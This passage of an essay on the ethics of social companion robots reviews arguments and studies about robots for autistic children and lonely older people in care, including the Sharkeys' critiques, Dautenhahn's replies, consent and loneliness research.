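The evidence for her insistence on having another person present is better, although it comes from ordinary teaching. In *Social robots*, de Winter, Dodou and colleagues (2026) analysed studies in which robots taught cognitive skills. Compared with human teachers, robots that taught alongside a person had a large positive effect (d = 0.88), while robots that replaced the teacher had none (d = −0.06). Social skills may work differently, and a robot and a teacher together provide more help than a teacher alone.

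### Robot nannies

The best-known argument against letting children bond with robots concerns childcare. In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Noel and Amanda Sharkey looked at robots that companies in Japan and South Korea were developing to watch and entertain young children. The marketing for one, a Hello Kitty robot, recommended it to parents without much time to spend with their child.

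The Sharkeys begin with evidence that children readily treat robots as friends. In one study they cite, children still saw a robot as a possible companion after researchers showed them how it worked. The Sharkeys then draw on attachment theory, which studies the bond between a young child and a main carer. A secure bond needs a carer who understands why a child is upset, because a child who has lost a toy needs a different response from one who has suffered abuse. A robot might recognise crying and react at once, but it would not understand the cause. The Sharkeys conclude that a child left mostly with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment to it, and might develop a serious attachment disorder.

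The Sharkeys have no direct evidence for this, since it would be unethical to raise children with robots to find out. They rely partly on Harry Harlow's experiments of the 1950s, in which baby monkeys clung to cloth-covered dummy mothers for comfort but still grew up with severely abnormal social behaviour. The Sharkeys acknowledge that a robot is more responsive than a dummy, and that occasional use may do no more harm than a few hours of television, especially if the child has a secure bond with a parent.

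Long hours of care by a robot are very different from a Kaspar session every few weeks. The Sharkeys cite Dautenhahn's work among the useful therapeutic applications of robots and raise "no ethical objections" to such uses. They also use "attachment" to mean something much deeper than the interest she wanted children to take in a robot playmate.

Sharkey and Sharkey think that the illusion that a robot has feelings becomes harmful when someone uses it "to lure a child into a false relationship with a robot", but Dautenhahn was willing to use a child's attachment to keep therapy going. A short, supervised session is probably acceptable by the Sharkeys' standard, but a robot playmate that a child will not give up might not be.

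They also worry that people will argue that a robot is better than nothing, and then buy robots when children need more staff. Kaspar has not reduced the need for staff so far. The nursery required two adults at each session and often cancelled sessions before Christmas because it could not spare them. But Dautenhahn's group is automating Kaspar to make the adult's job easier, which will also make it more tempting for a school to leave the robot alone with a child, something her rule forbids but nothing in the robot prevents.

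Dautenhahn helped to start the debate over the Sharkeys' article but did not answer them in it. Moral Machines' *Robot Nannies* (2009) reproduces her invitation to other researchers to comment on the article in *Interaction Studies*, the journal she edits. The contents page of the journal's *Volume 11, Issue 2* (2010) lists 18 commentaries, none of them hers. Her statements that robots should not replace people predate the article, so they are not a reply to it.

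Joanna Bryson replied to the Sharkeys in *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*. She agreed with them on many points but thought they exaggerated the psychological threat. The Sharkeys responded in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) that they had wanted to open a conversation and found themselves in "the middle ground".

### Who can agree to it

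If the benefits are uncertain and attachment carries some risk, someone has to decide whether a child should take part. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (*Knowledge Isn't Power*, 2025) doubt that anyone can give properly informed consent to a social robot. People respond to a robot socially even when they know what it is, so they may not be free to act on that knowledge.

Berzuk and colleagues' main example is a 2012 study of one autistic boy who showed fewer autistic behaviours during about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot, than he did in class. The study's researchers had themselves raised the risk of "permanent attachment" and of a child coming to prefer robots to people. Berzuk and colleagues add that a child may tell a robot secrets without realising that it can record them. Parents may have to accept a company's standard contract or go without a robot they believe their child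 needs. Berzuk and colleagues argue that informed consent may then be no more than "a convenient legal fiction". They want designers to reduce the gap between what a robot seems to be and what it is, but do not call for a ban.

This is a legal and ethical argument, without data on what parents or children understood. The nursery study avoided part of the problem by letting parents allow their child to play with Kaspar without agreeing to share any information with the researchers, and by holding a session only if the child wanted it. A child can refuse to play without understanding how a robot works. But the children who most need this protection, those who have grown very attached to the robot, are unlikely to refuse.

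## Older people in care: whether a robot may keep them company

Dautenhahn wanted robots to help autistic children connect with other people and then be withdrawn. This is harder in a care home, where a resident may have few people to connect with and the robot may stay for good. Critics fear that if it stays, the resident may come to prefer it to human company, and other people may treat it as a reason to stay away.

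Sherry Turkle, an American sociologist who studies how people relate to machines, is known for the first objection. She calls robots "relational artifacts" if their makers want people to form a relationship with them. As Dautenhahn and colleagues summarise her argument, people may end up preferring such robots to other people because the robots are easy, predictable and don't judge. The argument does not depend on deception, since people could know exactly what the robot is and still find it easier to be with than their own family.

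Prescott and Robillard (2020), in *Are friends electric?*, are less troubled by one-sided relationships. They point out that people value plenty of unequal bonds, such as those with pets or people they care for, and they would judge a relationship with a robot by its benefits and risks. This is a fair answer to the complaint that robot company isn't authentic, but it doesn't address Turkle's prediction about what happens to a person's other relationships.

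### The Sharkeys' six concerns

The second objection is the main theme of *Granny and the robots* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2012), which sets out six concerns about robots in elder care. Robots might reduce human contact, make people feel like objects with little control over their lives, invade their privacy, restrict their freedom, and deceive or infantilise them. The sixth concern is how far a frail or confused person should be able to command a robot. The Sharkeys ask, for example, what a robot should do if someone orders it to throw them off a balcony.

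Loss of human contact comes up with every kind of robot they consider. A feeding machine removes a carer's reason to sit with someone at lunch. If a son can visit by remote-controlled robot, he may not get in the car. A companion robot could ease a family's guilt: "Don't worry about Granny, she's got the robot to talk to". To show what is at stake, the Sharkeys cite research linking isolation to ill health, including a five-year study of 823 older people in Chicago in which the lonelier ones were more likely to develop Alzheimer's disease. (Early dementia can also make people withdraw, so the link does not prove that loneliness causes it.)

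This complicates Dautenhahn's emphasis on useful work, because a robot that fetches a glass of water may replace a person who would have brought it and stayed to talk.

Infantilisation means treating an adult like a child, and giving an older person a furry robot seal can look like an obvious example. The Sharkeys compare robot pets with the dolls that some homes give to people with dementia, a practice that critics say treats old age as a second childhood. But they don't think robots must have this effect. They cite research by Turkle and colleagues in which older people felt they had social "permission" to play with robots because the researchers presented it as a valued, grown-up activity.

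The Sharkeys suggest guidelines, and eventually laws, on how long someone could be left alone with a robot, rather than a ban. A companion robot might also keep track of its owner's human contact and alert carers when there was too little. They accept that a robot can give people something to talk about. They describe an 84-year-old man who had had a stroke and talked much more to his children after he was introduced to an Aibo.

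### The reply from Hertfordshire

Dautenhahn, Campbell and Syrdal took up these objections in their 2015 paper on care homes, naming Turkle and the Sharkeys. They also asked whether researchers in their field should concentrate on robots that provide company if these are "easier" to build. Engineers can already build a robot that plays games with people, whereas a robot that gives physical help has to handle objects and move around safely.

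They argue that it should come first because of loneliness, which they call a key problem in care homes, and not because it is easier. They also give reasons why residents and staff may not talk much to each other, many of them drawn from Anne Campbell's experience in care homes. Residents did not choose one another, and a home may put people with dementia alongside people who are dying of cancer. Some residents are paranoid or aggressive because of a psychiatric condition. Staff are often in a hurry, may not share a first language with residents, and may not enjoy repetitive conversations.

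Dautenhahn and colleagues concede that contact with a robot is mechanical and lacks the authenticity and depth of human contact, and that present robots cannot replace a comforting word or someone stroking your hand. They "do not argue for robots to replace carers or human contact in general". Their claim is limited to residents who can expect very little human contact. They say a robot could make these residents less lonely, both by interacting with them and by acting as a social mediator, a role Dautenhahn had earlier proposed for robots used with autistic children. Turkle co-wrote one of the studies they cite in support of the mediator role.

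The paper also considers a rival plan, in which robots do the physical work and staff use the time to talk with residents. The team replies that this would help with hurried staff but not necessarily with other problems, such as residents who don't get along. I find this the least convincing step, because a carer with more time could also sit with a resident who doesn't get along with the others. The rival plan also fits Dautenhahn's emphasis on useful tasks better than a robot that chats does.

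The paper raises the objection of infantilisation but does not return to it. A robot that fetches things and gives reminders is presumably less insulting to an adult than a toy, but the team does not make that argument.

### Three residents and three nurses

The paper's own evidence comes from a British care home. Residents and staff watched a play about how a home robot that did not speak affected relationships in a household. Three months later, an interviewer talked for 15 to 20 minutes each with three residents, who all had learning or physical disabilities, and then with three experienced nurses. The interviewer took notes by hand because recording seemed more intrusive.

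One resident said the most important thing a robot could give her was psychological care. She wanted it to "make me feel lovely in myself", to dance with her, and to be chatty and nod to show it had heard. The other two asked for practical help. One wanted help with tidying her room and perhaps, in future, with eating, and the other wanted the robot to comb her hair. Someone also asked for a robot that would start a conversation and acknowledge what it heard about a sore knee.

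All three nurses thought robots could help with physical and psychological care, though they still preferred a human colleague. They liked the idea of a robot that could hold a conversation and stimulate residents. One said it would be "helpful when staff are busy".

These answers can support either side. The residents wanted attention, and at least one was happy to get it from a machine. But a person who combs your hair or helps you eat also touches you and talks to you, which is why the Sharkeys worry about automating such tasks. And if staff are always busy, a robot that talks to residents when staff are busy would become the replacement for human company that critics fear.

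Six interviews can suggest what some people might want, but not how common those wishes are. None of the six had lived with a robot. They were imagining one from a play they had seen three months earlier, set in a private household. The robot in the play never spoke, so the residents' wish for conversation was not a reaction to how well a robot conversed. The interviews could not test whether a robot would make anyone less lonely, or whether staff would spend less time with a resident who had one.

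### Better than neglect, or worse than care

Dautenhahn and her colleagues can be right and so can the critics, because she and her colleagues compare a robot's company with having very little human contact, while the critics compare it with good care. The Sharkeys give the example of a prisoner in solitary confinement, who might benefit from a robot companion but would benefit far more from friendly company.

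They apply the same test to the research. In a 2008 study by Marian Banks and colleagues, residents of care facilities who spent time with either an Aibo robot dog or a real dog became less lonely than residents who got neither. This shows that a robot dog can be better than no visit, but not how it would compare with a person who came to chat. Dautenhahn and colleagues themselves mention a home that introduced chickens, which were popular with residents and staff, so there are other options besides a robot or nothing.

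For an individual resident tonight, though, neglect may be the right comparison, because refusing the resident a robot does not bring a human visitor. *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, a 2026 paper, notes that people with dementia in long-term care often have few opportunities for meaningful activity.

The same reasoning becomes a problem when a care home or a government adopts it as policy. Dautenhahn's condition is that the resident would otherwise have very little human contact, and the worse a home is staffed, the more of its residents meet that condition. Once they have robots, the home is under less pressure to hire. Dautenhahn seems sincere in rejecting the replacement of people with robots, but this is only her intention, and other people will set the budget.

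Ontario, where she now works, shows why the cause of the shortage matters. According to Telfer Knowledge Hub's *Companions in care*, the province's 627 long-term care homes have $6.8 billion in funding, and analysts think adequate staffing would take another $1.8 billion, or about a quarter more. On these figures, low staffing is partly a political choice, and money spent on robots could have gone towards staff. But workers may also be scarce. Research Money's opinion article *The friend she needs to call* says Ontario will need more than 50,000 additional personal support workers by 2032, and its author, who studies conversational AI, argues that recruitment alone cannot close the gap. Better pay might attract more workers, but if the province still could not find enough, robots would displace fewer of them than critics fear.

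To find out whether robots replace people, researchers would have to record staff hours and family visits before and after a care home gets robots. The studies the Sharkeys reviewed mostly measured loneliness, mood, stress and communication.

One British pilot tries to offer older people AI companionship while keeping human visitors. Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), written by two researchers at Cardiff University, describes an app whose AI characters talk to older people who live alone. The scheme is meant to supplement the waiting list for human befrienders at its partner charity, Age UK South Gloucestershire. Volunteers also help people learn to use the app. This is close to what Dautenhahn and colleagues had in mind, though people on the waiting list may be easier to neglect when they have an AI to talk to.

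### What older people and carers told ACCOMPANY

The ACCOMPANY home-robot project consulted many more people than the six in the care home. In *Care, monitoring, and companionship*, Jenkins and Draper (2015) report on 21 focus groups with 123 people in Britain, France and the Netherlands. Some groups were made up of older people aged 62 to 95, and others of professional carers or of relatives and friends who gave care. Dautenhahn and other project members helped collect the data and begin the analysis.

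The groups discussed four invented cases. In one, the daughter of Frank, an isolated 89-year-old, wants the robot to help him join an online fishing forum, but he isn't keen. In another, a robot refuses to cooperate with 70-year-old Nina when she is rude. Some participants objected that a robot is a machine, so rudeness doesn't apply to it. But participants tended to switch between ways of seeing the robot, depending on which suited their view of the case.

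Many older participants liked the idea of a robot that took their blood pressure and passed the result to a nurse. Others called such monitoring unethical or "Big Brother-ish". The older people's groups accepted it more readily than the carers' groups did. This surprised the researchers, because older people's privacy was at stake. Some professional carers worried that the robot would monitor them too.

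Monitoring could make the robot worse company, because an older person may not confide in something that reports to the nurse. Jenkins and Draper argue that safety should come before companionship. They think physical health care probably brings greater benefits, and cite two earlier reviews that found the evidence for companion robots weak. Unlike Dautenhahn, they do not think a robot's company is inherently worse than a person's. They would object to replacing people with a robot only to the extent that its company was less rewarding.

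The Sharkeys suspect that designers often put carers' convenience before the older person's welfare. Jenkins and Draper reply that carers have interests of their own, which should sometimes prevail. In their example, 75-year-old Louis won't let the robot report his falls, and his family ends up nursing him after a fall.

*Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (Sorell and Draper, 2014) sets out the project's ethical framework, which has six values: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. Autonomy normally comes first, even before safety. If an older woman would rather risk a week of bruises than use her walking frame, she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders, just as a younger adult can take small risks. She may also choose whom to see, or to see nobody.

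Sorell and Draper's framework gives older people's wishes more weight than Dautenhahn's conditions or the Sharkeys' proposed limits do. A resident who wants to dance with a robot may do so, and Frank may ignore the fishing forum. But Sorell and Draper wrote the framework for people who live at home and can make their own decisions. It gives less guidance for a care-home resident with dementia, who may not be able to refuse a robot or ask for a person instead.

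Sorell and Draper said that a robot can have "presence", meaning that a person near it no longer feels alone. A child's old cuddly toy has presence, unlike a bed. But they doubted that an expensive humanoid like the project's Care-O-bot was the right answer to loneliness. Video calls with real people and a simpler robot might do more for less money, and visits in person might be best of all. Their doubt is relevant to the question about research priorities, since they thought a humanoid's real advantage, cost aside, was combining company with fetching and carrying.

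The project also had the robot correct its users' manners, which is arguably more infantilising for an 80-year-old than having a toy seal. Partners in Siena gave the robot a display that showed "displeasure" when its user was impatient, to help isolated people keep up their social skills. Sorell and Draper thought this might benefit even a user who didn't much like it.

### A survey during lockdown

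During the COVID-19 pandemic, the alternative to a robot's company could be no company at all. Canada banned family visits to care homes for a time. In *Social Companion Robots to Reduce Isolation*, Ghafurian, Ellard and Dautenhahn (2020) asked people whether the pandemic had changed their view of robots as companions. They surveyed 102 people in Canada in May and June 2020 and 132 others in January 2021, recruiting both groups through an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

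People whose lives had changed in the pandemic reported a greater change in their view of companion robots than people whose lives had not. People with a relative over 80 who lived alone or in a care home also reported a greater change (p < 0.05). Lonelier people said they were more likely to buy an affordable social robot (p < 0.001). The second survey gave similar results.

It is less clear that opinion moved in the robots' favour. The possible answers ran from "not changed at all" to "completely changed", so they measured how much a view had changed but not in which direction. The team interpreted the change as positive, which is plausible because people who reported more change were also more willing to buy a robot. But loneliness did not predict a change of view, and people whose lives had improved in the pandemic also reported a change, so isolation cannot be the whole explanation.

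The respondents were about 34 years old on average, and they did not meet a robot during the survey. Games were the most popular task, and dancing, which one of the care-home residents had asked for, was the least popular. One respondent insisted that a robot must keep up the illusion of being sentient, "otherwise it is a tool, not a companion", whereas Dautenhahn's own definition of a companion is close to that of a tool that behaves politely.

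Ghafurian and colleagues say it is "not our intention" to promote replacing human contact. They see a role for robots where such contact is prohibited, as in a pandemic, or "impossible", as for socially isolated older adults. The law kept visitors out during lockdown, but in an ordinary year people could still visit an isolated older adult. Calling contact "impossible" in that case accepts a claim that critics want to contest.

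Bradwell, Winnington and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical perceptions towards real-world use of companion robots with older people*, found that the people likely to buy robots for relatives were less worried than the philosophers. They surveyed 67 visitors to an exhibition, with an average age of 28, after the visitors had handled robot pets. Forty had no ethical concerns, and 39 would have bought a robot pet for an older relative. When asked to rate possible problems from 1 to 7, the visitors worried most about unequal access for poorer people (4.72), followed by the use of robots for carers' convenience (3.98). Infantilisation scored 3.45 and reduced human contact 3.06. This suggests that families may not resist robots on ethical grounds. The Sharkeys could still be right, since they fear partly that robots will relieve families of guilt.

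### Whether robots make people less lonely

*Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness*, a 2025 scoping review, cites earlier work suggesting that social robots such as robot animals can improve mood and quality of life and reduce loneliness. The results depended on the robot, where people lived and how severe their dementia was. Paro, a robot seal, seemed to help people with advanced dementia more. These people are also the least able to say whether they find it demeaning, and the review found that studies of digital treatment rarely discussed ethics.

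The Cardiff researchers describe loneliness as a feeling that one's relationships are insufficient, which is different from being alone. A robot in the room will not necessarily change that feeling, so they think it more useful for technology to help people keep up with friends and family. This supports the part of Dautenhahn's argument about robots as mediators more than the part about direct company. Research on conversational robots often focuses on direct company instead. *Exploring robot-led activities between people living with dementia and family care partners*, a 2026 paper, notes that robots with large language models typically talk to one person at a time.

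Language models may remove one of the practical barriers that Campbell described by letting robots talk to residents in their own language. But in several Canadian care homes, Lillian Hung's team found that residents who did not speak English sometimes had less access to social robots, according to the University of British Columbia's *IDEA Lab Highlights Ethical Approaches to Using Social Robots in Long-Term Care*.

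The University of Waterloo's *Co-Design of a Social Robot with Older Adults* describes a study that invites older people to help develop social robots for daily life and health care. Dautenhahn's co-author Moojan Ghafurian and the roboticist Yue Hu lead the study at Waterloo. Dautenhahn is not one of its named investigators, but the study involves the age group missing from her 2005 survey of potential users.

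Turkle's prediction is harder to test, because a preference for robots over people could take years to develop. Early robots had trouble keeping people's interest. The Sharkeys quote the director of a Japanese care home whose residents tired of a talking robot after about a month and preferred stuffed animals. Robots that converse well might hold people's attention for longer, but long studies are still rare and small. *UNH's Dementia Care Robot Project Enters Home Testing* describes a University of New Hampshire pilot that puts autonomous robots in the homes of people with dementia, with five families taking part for about six months each.
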